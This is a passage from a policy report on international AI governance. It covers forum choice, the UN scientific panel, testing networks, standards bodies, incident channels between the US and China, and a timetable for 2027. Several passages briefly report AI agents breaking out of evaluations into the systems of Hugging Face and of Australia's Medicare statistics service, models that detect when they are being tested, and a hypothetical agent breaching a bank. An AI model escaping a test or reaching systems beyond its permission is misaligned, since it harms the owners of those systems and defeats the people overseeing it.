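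A coalition's opponents can also take advantage of overlap between forums. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on cybercrime in 2001, and some states that had not helped draft it refused to join. They pressed instead for a UN treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. Companies can choose between forums too, since at least four international bodies write AI standards. Alter and Meunier describe governments that invited the election monitors they expected to be most favourable, then used conflicting reports to defend suspect elections. An AI developer that could choose among several countries' testing institutes might do the same with safety evaluations.

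A government may also consider later disputes when it picks a forum. Busch (2007), in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, argues that a government bringing a trade complaint considers where the precedent will be most useful. A WTO ruling might help it against many other countries, but those countries could also use the ruling against it. By the same reasoning, a government that wants another country's test results might prefer a bilateral deal, so that no third country can demand test results from it.

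Powerful states usually have the advantage in forum shopping, because they can send experts to every meeting and make a new venue worth joining. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) cites research finding that the United States led most successful shifts between forums. Weaker states sometimes succeed too. After losing at the WTO, developing countries got bodies such as the World Health Organization to endorse wider access to medicines, and used those statements to win more flexibility in the patent rules.

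It is unclear how often any of this happens. Alter and Meunier report a suspicion that governments have fewer real choices of forum than scholars imagine. The harm probably depends on how similar the forums are. Pratt (2018) argues in *Race to the Bottom?* that forum shopping generally weakens cooperation where institutions can substitute for one another. Two bodies that certify models as safe would be substitutes, and developers could favour the more lenient one. A body that tests models and a fund that trains regulators in poorer countries would not compete in this way.

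Small forums can also make large ones less useful. *Overlapping Institutions in Trade Policy* (Davis 2009) describes how governments settle easier trade issues elsewhere and leave the hardest for the WTO. WTO negotiators then have fewer easy gains to offer in exchange for difficult concessions. If the G7 settled every AI question on which rich democracies agree, the UN might have only the disputed ones left to negotiate.

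### One central institution or many

Some people would replace the patchwork with a single body. Kerry and colleagues name UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever among those who have called for an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The agency that the three OpenAI founders proposed in May 2023 would inspect the most powerful systems, require audits and restrict how companies deploy those systems.

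The best argument for such an agency comes from the minimum rule. Where that rule applies, a system of several regulators is only as safe as the weakest one a developer can choose. A single agency that included every relevant state would leave developers no weaker regulator to choose.

Cihon and colleagues found further advantages of a central body in the history of earlier institutions. The WTO is so influential that the drafters of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Environmental governance has no such centre, and its treaties have worked against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged manufacturers to replace CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and its parties agreed to phase those down only decades later. A central body is also cheaper for poor countries and civil society groups to take part in, since they cannot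 send people to dozens of meetings.

The same history shows how slow large negotiations can be. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to cut tariffs by 26 percent. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to cut them by 38 percent. Cihon and colleagues also warn that a central institution may be hard to reform and gives lobbyists a single target. It must also choose between strict rules and wide membership, and the states that lead in AI may be the least willing to accept strict rules.

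"Should Artificial Intelligence Governance Be Centralised?" (2020) concludes that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that a bad one could be worse than fragmentation because it might block better efforts. It recommends monitoring whether existing bodies contradict one another, coordinate their work and fill the gaps. One remaining gap is the lack of a binding agreement on frontier models.

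Roberts and colleagues doubt that governments could create a strong agency, because rival states see AI as a source of economic and military advantage, and international institutions already struggle with overlapping mandates and too many parties. They are not reassured by the nuclear precedent. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, but it gained substantive powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. There was also a consensus about the danger of nuclear weapons, but there is none about the danger of AI. They add that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to nuclear material. That seems right for open-weight models, which anyone can copy, but too strong for frontier training, which depends on chips from very few suppliers.

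They would rather strengthen the links between existing bodies. The OECD could supply expert guidance for now, preferably with a mandate from the G20, because many states regard the OECD as unrepresentative. They cite climate policy as a precedent, since governments turned to more decentralised action after the Copenhagen conference failed in 2009. Global emissions kept rising for years afterwards, so the example is better evidence that this approach can get many governments to act than that it can solve the problem.

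Kerry and colleagues go further and treat having many forums as a strength. If one forum fails, others can continue, and governments can compare the results of different approaches. Their model is the internet, which runs on standards from a loose group of organisations with no central governing body. They admit that the internet also spread harmful information and that engineers had to add security later. Risking faults in order to experiment is reasonable when engineers can repair them afterwards, but loss of control over AI might not be repairable. Brookings, which published the analysis, discloses that Meta and Microsoft are among its donors and says that donations did not influence the findings.

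Politics may matter more than the dispute over design. Keohane and Victor expect a single comprehensive institution only when nearly all the most powerful states want similar things. The United States and China currently don't want similar things. At a panel in February 2026, Bella Wilkinson of Chatham House called global consensus on governing AI "a no-go", according to Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution* (2026). She proposed starting with small coalitions on priority issues and then using multilateral bodies to widen them.

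A single agency and a network could also coexist, with the agency limited to one task. Inspecting the largest training runs seems the best candidate, because a lenient rival body would do the most damage there. Setting standards and helping poorer countries require a central authority less.

### What sets the timetable

The G7 and G20 change their chair every year, and the new chair chooses many of the priorities. Japan chaired the G7 when it took up AI in 2016 and again when it produced the 2023 code of conduct. A chair that dislikes a project can neglect it for a year without formally ending it.

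Annual summits pressure leaders to announce something. Raustiala and Victor found that broad negotiations with a public deadline, such as the 1992 Rio conference, usually produced an agreement even when governments still disagreed, though the text was often vague enough to hide their differences. Specialised talks under less pressure moved quickly when the main parties agreed and stalled when they did not. A deadline is therefore more useful for finishing a nearly settled text than for resolving a basic conflict.

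Treaties move more slowly. Many have a review conference about every five years, at which the parties can interpret or extend the rules. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention last held one in November and December 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT during its first week. Ratification adds further delay. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force, a total of eleven years, which is about as long as OpenAI has existed.

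Cihon and colleagues suggest ways to keep rules current, including regular renegotiation, expiry clauses, and separate modules that governments can add later. A coalition could put lasting duties, such as reporting serious incidents, in a treaty and leave the technical thresholds to a committee that meets more often. Member states would have to trust that committee, since it could make their obligations much more demanding.

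Organisers can choose a date by working backwards from the forum's next decision point. Suppose a coalition wants G20 leaders to endorse an incident-notification procedure in November 2027. Ministers would need to settle the main terms by September, and officials would need a full draft by June. If the core group has to agree on its own text by March, it has only three months from December 2026 to find out what the party hardest to persuade would accept. If that is too little time, the group can ask for less or aim for a later meeting. It should also have another forum ready, because a government that prefers no agreement can simply wait for the deadline to pass.

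### Dates for 2027

Several events in 2027 are already fixed, though some do not yet have an exact day.

| When | What happens | Why it matters to a coalition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | A new UN Secretary-General takes office | Guterres, who supports a central agency, leaves |
| All year | The United States chairs the G7 | A government that rejects mandatory AI rules sets the agenda |
| All year | Britain chairs the G20 | The sponsor of the Manchester Compact leads a forum that includes the US and China |
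| During the year | Switzerland hosts the next AI summit in Geneva | Companies and governments can make pledges together |
| During the year | The UN holds its second Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in New York | All UN members can take part |
| 2 August | The EU AI Act's duties extend to general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 | Developers have to bring older models into line |
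| September | The General Assembly opens the session in which it will review its 2024 Global Digital Compact | States can revise the UN's role in AI |
| 2 December | The EU's deferred rules begin to apply to many high-risk AI systems | Companies will want standards they can use to comply |
| By the end of the year | Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention hold their next review conference | They can discuss AI's effect on biological weapons |

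A coalition that wants binding duties for developers will probably find the G20 chair more helpful than the G7 chair in 2027, although the United States can block consensus in both forums. Britain takes over the G7 in 2028 under the usual rotation, so a proposal that stalls there in 2027 could return a year later under a friendlier chair, unless the technology has made it obsolete.

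## Forums for shared science, testing methods and standards

AI issues are easiest to place in a forum when most governments want a common answer and need experts to find it. These issues include what the evidence shows about risks, how to test a model, what companies should disclose and which procedures to standardise. A government gives up little by taking part, so a forum's expertise usually matters more than its voting rule.

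### The UN's scientific panel

In the UN's Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments agreed to create a scientific panel on AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the panel's rules. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. They write one report a year, plus shorter briefs when they see a need. Their work excludes military AI and must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can assess the evidence but not tell governments what to do.

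The UN General Assembly adopted these rules without a vote in August 2025, but the choice of members was more contentious. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that they came from more than 2,600 candidates reviewed by two UN agencies and the UN's digital office. When the list reached the General Assembly in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. According to the UN's account of the meeting, the American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against it. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian member's links to state institutions. The Philippine Daily Inquirer reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

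The panel still has two American members, and two Chinese ones. Scientists who serve in a personal capacity don't need their government's support, so shared science is much easier to organise than a treaty.

The members of the United Nations panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The report's main theme is what they call an evidence dilemma, in which governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI but may get it too late to act. The panel also explains why test results can mislead. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, a model may have memorised the answers to a public test, and some models can tell when someone is testing them. The panel counted over 40 types of governance instrument, such as codes of ethics and technical standards, but found that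 their effectiveness is rarely measured. It also listed questions it could not yet answer, including how far AI raises the risk of a deliberately created pandemic.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, compares the panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments help set the IPCC's questions and approve its summaries for policymakers, and each cycle takes six to seven years. The AI panel reports every year, and no government approves its text. Developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding it, but richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for political influence. The richer countries' design is faster, but governments probably find it harder to disown a summary they have approved.

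The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has already worked that quickly. In September 2026, it published a brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes the brief as an advance unedited version, timed for the week when world leaders gather in New York. Oweke notes that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

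Critics also question the panel's independence. Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Oweke. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its* that the panel has not shown how it secures its independence. Ahmed (2026) reports in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assesses. The General Assembly's rules require members to disclose conflicts of interest but don't require anyone to publish the disclosures. Publishing them would be an easy improvement, as would publishing the panel's procedures for handling evidence and disagreements, which Britain asked for when the General Assembly appointed the members.

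### A second scientific report

The *International AI Safety Report* is older than the UN panel. Governments commissioned it at the first AI summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The second full edition came out in February 2026.

| | UN scientific panel | *International AI Safety Report* |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | 40 members whom the General Assembly appointed | A team of over 30 under Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist |
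| Role of governments | They can nominate candidates, then vote on the list | They nominate advisers, who comment on drafts |
| Subject | Benefits, risks and effects of non-military AI | Risks at the frontier of general-purpose AI |
| Secretariat | Several UN bodies | UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec |
| US government | Voted against the members | Supported the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one |

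Over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India, the EU and the UN, nominated advisers for the 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues do not list the United States among them. *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, from the newsletter equitablefutures (2026), quotes Bengio telling TIME that the US government had commented on earlier versions but "declined to sign the final version". He called the refusal largely symbolic.

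There are two reports partly because the UN took longer to act, but some researchers had recommended having two. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) proposed both a broad UN process involving member states and a separate, independent report on advanced AI. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024), which helped bring these researchers together, pointed out that AI's effects are harder to measure than climate change and more entangled in geopolitical rivalry. The current arrangement is close to the researchers' proposal. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects from the 2026 edition, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work.

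Having two reports is useful because either could end. The General Assembly can change or end the panel's mandate in the review that begins in September 2027, and the other report depends heavily on British support. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Bengio co-chairs the panel and chairs the other report, at least two more panel members were senior advisers to that report, and the panel cites it for several of its own claims, including the evidence dilemma. A negotiator therefore shouldn't present the two reports as independent confirmations of the same finding.

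### The network of testing institutes

Scientific reports summarise what researchers already know, but governments also need comparable results on particular models. In November 2024, government testing bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. China is not a member. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) describes its members as technical organisations.

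The network has run joint tests in which institutes try the same methods and compare results. In the first, a 2024 pilot, experts from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, languages and its tendency to invent facts.

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a larger exercise to test whether models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea as the other participants. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts, covering ten languages and five kinds of harm, including violent crime and breaches of privacy. They gave the prompts to two open-weight models, then had both people and another AI model judge the answers. The strength of the safeguards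 varied with the language and the type of harm, and the AI judge's reliability also varied. A government that relied on English tests and automated marking could therefore overestimate how safe a model is for its citizens.

A third exercise tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The teams concentrated on problems with the tests because methods for testing agents were still immature. The exercise is therefore useful to other testers, but it provides little evidence about which agents are safe.

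In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and announces that Britain will become its coordinator. Dropping "safety" probably also made it easier for the United States to stay, since the Trump administration had already removed the word from its own institute's name. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) still lists all ten founding members, including the United States.

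The network has since moved from running exercises to publishing guidance. Early in 2026 it published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated tests, which the American agency NIST also publicised in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. Its members later met in Seoul to continue that work, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. In July the network issued a best-practice document on automated evaluation of language models (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026).

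The United States therefore still took part in the network in 2026, while it was opposing the UN panel. However, the network can't require developers to hand over models or members to use its methods.

### What companies report under the Hiroshima Process

The G7's 2023 code of conduct came out of talks called the Hiroshima Process. It lists eleven actions for developers of advanced AI, including testing models before and after release, publishing their limitations and protecting their weights from theft. In February 2025 the OECD launched a framework for companies to report what they do about these commitments.

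Any developer can take part by answering a questionnaire. Its seven sections cover topics such as how the developer assesses risks, protects its systems, handles incidents and labels AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers but doesn't verify them. Twenty organisations reported in the first round, in 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies. No leading Chinese developer took part.

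The OECD's review of those reports found that large technology companies generally had more developed methods than smaller organisations. Many used adversarial testing, in which people or other AI systems try to make a model misbehave. Tools for showing where AI-generated content came from were less advanced. This information about procedure is useful, but a company can describe an impressive testing programme without revealing what it found. Asking for the number of serious incidents, or for results on a common test, would make the reports much more informative, but it might drive some companies away while participation is voluntary.

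Political support for the code has weakened. According to Lawfare, the G7's tone has shifted from early enthusiasm for AI to concern about safety and back to a focus on prosperity. At Évian in June 2026, the leaders left the Hiroshima Process out of their statements but included executives of frontier AI companies in their discussions, as Tanner and colleagues report. Because the OECD has permanent staff, it can keep the framework running while the leaders focus on other things.

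### How a technical standard becomes a rule

Technical standards are documents that define terms, procedures or product requirements. ISO and the IEC jointly run the main international committee for AI standards, SC 42. It published a common AI vocabulary in 2022 and a standard for managing AI inside an organisation, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023. Auditors can certify that a company follows the management standard, for example by assigning responsibilities and reviewing risks, but certification doesn't mean that any particular model is safe.

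Experts draft a standard, and national standards bodies comment and then vote on it. A draft normally passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 40 participating countries vote and nobody else does, 11 can block it. Each country has one vote, so neither the United States nor China can impose a text or veto one alone. Their advantage is in the drafting, where they can send more experts.

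Standards are voluntary, but governments can give them legal force. Under the EU AI Act, a company that follows a European standard listed for the purpose is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. World Trade Organization rules also push governments to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A coalition that gets its test method into such a standard may therefore influence countries outside the coalition.

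The disadvantage is delay. The European Commission asked for standards to support the AI Act by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that date, which was a main reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems. A three-year process is suitable for standards on vocabulary or management procedures, but much less so for tests of frontier models, because developers may replace the models several times before the vote.

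### Political choices inside technical work

Some critics object that technical bodies settle political questions where few people can see them. They are partly right. Suppose a model refuses 96 percent of dangerous requests in each of nine languages but only 70 percent in a tenth. Its average is 93.4 percent. If the pass mark is 90 percent, the model passes a test based on the average but fails one based on its weakest language. Whether speakers of the tenth language should have the same protection is a political question, but a technical committee could be asked to decide it as a choice between two scoring formulas.

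The people who write standards may also have a stake in the outcome. In early 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported that more than half the members of the European committee writing AI standards came from companies or consultancies. Leaving companies out would make the standards worse, but small firms, poorer countries and civil society groups are seldom there to question the companies.

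Standards can be difficult to access because standards bodies usually sell them. In March 2024, in a case about toy safety and other standards, the EU's Court of Justice held that standards supporting EU legislation form part of EU law and that the public interest required free access to the ones in dispute.

A sensible division of labour is for experts to develop the measurement and governments to decide in public what result is acceptable. The UN panel's non-prescriptive mandate follows a similar principle. Measurement still involves political choices, as the averaging example shows, so committees should also publish the alternatives they rejected and explain what difference each would have made. This would take some extra time, but governments may be more willing to use a method if they have seen the reasons for choosing it.

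### Partners, forums and dates

Existing forums are good enough for all four tasks, and a new body would mostly compete for the same experts.

| Task | Partners to approach first | Forum | Realistic timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared science | Scientists from many countries, including the US and China | UN panel, with the *International AI Safety Report* for frontier risks | Annual reports, with briefs within months |
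| Test methods | Britain, Singapore, Japan and the US | International testing network | Six to twelve months for a joint exercise |
| Company reports | Developers already reporting, then those missing | OECD | A revised questionnaire in about a year |
| Lasting standards | National standards bodies, including China's | SC 42 | About three years |

The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) plans its first comprehensive report for 2027, in time for the UN's second Global Dialogue in New York. Researchers who want to influence the report should offer evidence early in the year. Governments that value the panel should start gathering support for its mandate before the September review, because the United States is likely to oppose it again.

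China's absence is the testing network's main weakness. The network could invite Chinese institutes to one exercise on a less sensitive subject, such as safety across languages, without making China a member. Once a method has worked in several exercises, the members could propose it to SC 42, where China has a vote. If the network published each method immediately, Chinese developers could use it during the years before a standard is ready.

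For company reporting, organisers should probably spend 2027 recruiting more developers through the OECD rather than asking the G7 for stricter commitments while the United States chairs it. Questions about actual test results can wait until Britain takes the chair in 2028.

In its July report, the UN panel said the testing network, the standards bodies and the OECD's AI partnership were each "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and suggested a permanent UN platform where governments, scientists and frontier developers could talk. That would help the many governments outside the smaller groups. But experts can develop a good test without involving all 193 UN member states, and a UN platform would be more useful for deciding what to do with the results.

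## Forums for incidents, misuse and security crises

Governments can compare test methods without revealing much. It is harder to share a warning that an AI system has escaped its developer's control, or that attackers have found a way into a hospital network. Such a warning can embarrass the sender or help anyone who wants to copy the attack, and it may be useless within hours. In forums for these issues, wide membership usually matters less than speed, secrecy and the presence of the strongest powers.

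### The US-China channel for AI incidents

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had held no official AI talks since May 2024, a gap that Xiao (2026) called remarkable in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials discussed early warnings in New York just before Xi's state visit to Washington in September.

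The statements the two governments published after the visit went somewhat further than the first reports of the summit. In both statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two countries agree to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text uses "SI", for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text keeps "AI", although the White House said the leaders had agreed on the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Wang's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) reports that the two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

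The statements left out most of the details the channel needs to work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that they don't specify who would staff it, which incidents count or what either side should do after an alert. People close to the Chinese negotiators blamed a lack of time and said the specifics would wait until November, according to 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November US-China AI dialogue will discuss"), a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The commentary also lists as open questions how quickly a government must report and what should happen if it doesn't.

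Suppose an American developer's agent breaks out of a test and gets into a Chinese bank's computers. Chinese investigators may be able to trace the intrusion to the United States but unable to tell whether it was intentional. The US government could quickly tell China that it was an accident and explain how to block the agent. China would be more likely to believe the warning if it came with evidence China could check, such as the agent's logs, because a government that had ordered the attack could also call it an accident.

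The government also has to want to send the warning. Suppose that admitting an accident would do it 2 units of harm through embarrassment, while retaliation for a supposed attack would do 50. If the warning would remove the risk of retaliation, the government gains from sending it only when that risk is above 4 percent. Such a government would report alarming accidents and hide minor ones. The channel is therefore better suited to preventing escalation than to collecting lessons about how AI systems fail, which requires a broader reporting scheme.

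### What has happened since the summit

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A week after Bessent's speech, the governments had not announced a separate date for the November talks.

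Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent announced an understanding on military AI, described in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The leaders' next meeting is due at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

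The United States and China are still competing. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Before the September summit, Chinese commentators suggested that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race, according to Asia Times (2026). In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because of the value they place on AI in their competition. This rivalry is a good reason to doubt that they will soon agree to limit training, but it is a weaker objection to a warning channel, because rivals are especially likely to mistake each other's accidents for attacks.

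### Human control of weapons

The two countries had already reached one understanding about AI and weapons in Lima in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, written before the new dialogue began, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It was probably easy for both presidents to agree to, since neither is likely to have wanted a machine to make that decision.

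The Shenzhen understanding would cover much more, but Bessent described it in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and later that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved. Under the second version, a general could approve an operation and let software choose every target, which is what campaigners against autonomous weapons want to prevent. By 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

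The earlier talks also show how easily such a dialogue can lapse. The Geneva meeting of May 2024 had modest results, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), and the channel ended when the US administration changed. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to see the dialogue mainly as a way to stabilise relations, while the United States saw it as a way to manage risks from the technology.

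The 2026 US-China talks on AI grew out of trade negotiations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the September exchange as part of the two countries' economic consultations. Trade officials can offer concessions on other issues, but they don't run the cyber and military agencies that would have to recognise an incident and respond to it. The channel would be safer if career staff from those agencies ran it, since they are more likely to stay in their posts when a government changes.

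### What the Cold War agreements added later

The hotline between Washington and Moscow began with about as little detail as the AI channel. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American staff needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link. President Johnson used it during the Six-Day War of 1967 to tell Moscow that American planes were flying to help a damaged US ship, the *Liberty*, and were not joining the fighting.

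The hotline did not oblige either side to report anything, but in a 1971 agreement each country promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required the two navies' ships to keep clear of each other, banned simulated attacks and provided for annual meetings to review what had gone wrong. In 1987, the two countries agreed to open permanently staffed centres for exchanging notifications.

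An AI agreement modeled on the 1971 agreement could require a warning whenever one country's AI agent enters the other's computers without permission, or whenever someone steals a frontier model's weights. It could also follow the 1972 agreement by banning tests that put agents within reach of certain systems, such as those of hospitals and nuclear command networks. But private companies run most frontier AI, whereas nuclear weapons belonged to governments, so a government could send prompt alerts only if developers had to report these incidents to it promptly.

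A line is also useless if nobody answers. In August 2022, China cancelled several military talks with the United States over a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives. The following February, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that governments should start talking before a crisis so that it becomes a habit. Operators of the Moscow line tested it every hour, and governments could use an AI channel for regular drills and routine notices about minor incidents. A government that wanted to show its anger could still refuse to answer, but it would have to break off an established practice.

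### What close allies can share

The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their intelligence cooperation grew out of a 1946 British-American agreement. They issued statements on frontier models and cyber risk in June and September 2026.

Governments can publicly urge hospitals and banks to prepare, but they can't safely reveal in public how an agency learned of an attack or describe an unrepaired flaw. The five governments can exchange such details privately because they vet their staff to similar standards and use secure networks. They also follow a rule against passing on a partner's intelligence without that partner's permission.

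Larger groups have more trouble keeping secrets. Suppose each member independently has a 2 percent chance of leaking a given secret. (This figure is invented, and real members differ greatly.) The chance of at least one leak is then about 10 percent with five members, 33 percent with twenty and 98 percent with all 193 UN members. An agency that knows this will share less with a larger group, even if it trusts almost everyone in it.

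Close allies can still help outsiders by publishing their advice with the secret parts removed. In November 2023, British and American cyber agencies published guidelines for developing AI systems securely, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. The Five Eyes agencies followed in April 2024 with advice on deploying those systems. A bank in Brazil could use both documents without knowing what intelligence informed them.

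The arrangement depends heavily on the United States, where most of the leading developers are. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes a US group, announced in July, in which AI developers and providers of essential services share vulnerabilities that AI has found. The other four governments benefit only if American officials or companies pass the information on. A partner can lose access suddenly, as Ukraine did in March 2025, when the United States stopped sharing intelligence with it for about a week.

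An incident in Australia shows that even an ally needs a clear right to be told about incidents that affect it. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of the country's Medicare statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia's prime minister disclosed the incident on 23 September, about three months later. The US-China channel would not have helped, because the incident did not involve China. A simple agreement among the five could require developers to inform the government of any member country whose systems their models enter.

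### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

On the day of that disclosure, ministers discussed frontier AI in the UN Security Council. France, the Council's president for the month, had called the meeting, and its foreign minister chaired it. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), this was the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the members.

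France argued that AI is a matter of international security, and therefore for the Council, because it gives more people access to expertise they could use for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation describes the American and Chinese positions as opposites. Two days later, the White House announced the incident channel with China, so the US evidently objects to global rules but not to all international talks. Trump repeated the objection to global rules in Shenzhen in November, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

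Besides holding a briefing, the Council could impose sanctions or ask experts to investigate an incident. It could also order every UN member to change its laws, as it did in 2004, when resolution 1540 required all states to prohibit terrorists and other non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could require states to make it a crime to steal model weights or to use AI to design a biological weapon.

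A UN Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and fails if any permanent member votes against it, though abstentions do not block it. No permanent member can veto the calling of a meeting. Resolution 1540 was acceptable to all five permanent members because it targeted non-state groups they all feared and did not restrict their own arsenals. A resolution on criminal misuse of AI could be acceptable for the same reason, but an order to stop training frontier models would directly restrict the United States and China. Since 2022, the General Assembly has met to debate every veto, which makes a veto more embarrassing but does not overturn it.

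### Misuse needs wider membership

The Security Council's power to bind every state is attractive for dealing with misuse because the people responsible can work from almost any country. Police need cooperation from the countries where the attackers, victims and servers are. The 2001 cybercrime treaty requires each party to keep a contact point available day and night, and the UN's newer treaty provides for the same. These contacts can preserve evidence and trace suspects, but they help little when a government protects its hackers.

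Biological misuse also depends on suppliers. The weakest-link rule applies here because a buyer whose suspicious DNA order is refused by nine companies can go to a tenth. The Australia Group, in which 42 countries and the EU coordinate export controls on biological and chemical materials, is a practical place to agree on which orders and machines need checks, but China is not a member. The Biological Weapons Convention includes China and nearly every other state, but it has no inspectors and its parties decide by consensus.

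| Problem | Who has to take part | Forum to try first | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accident that looks like an attack | The two governments involved | US-China channel | Other countries that the accident affects |
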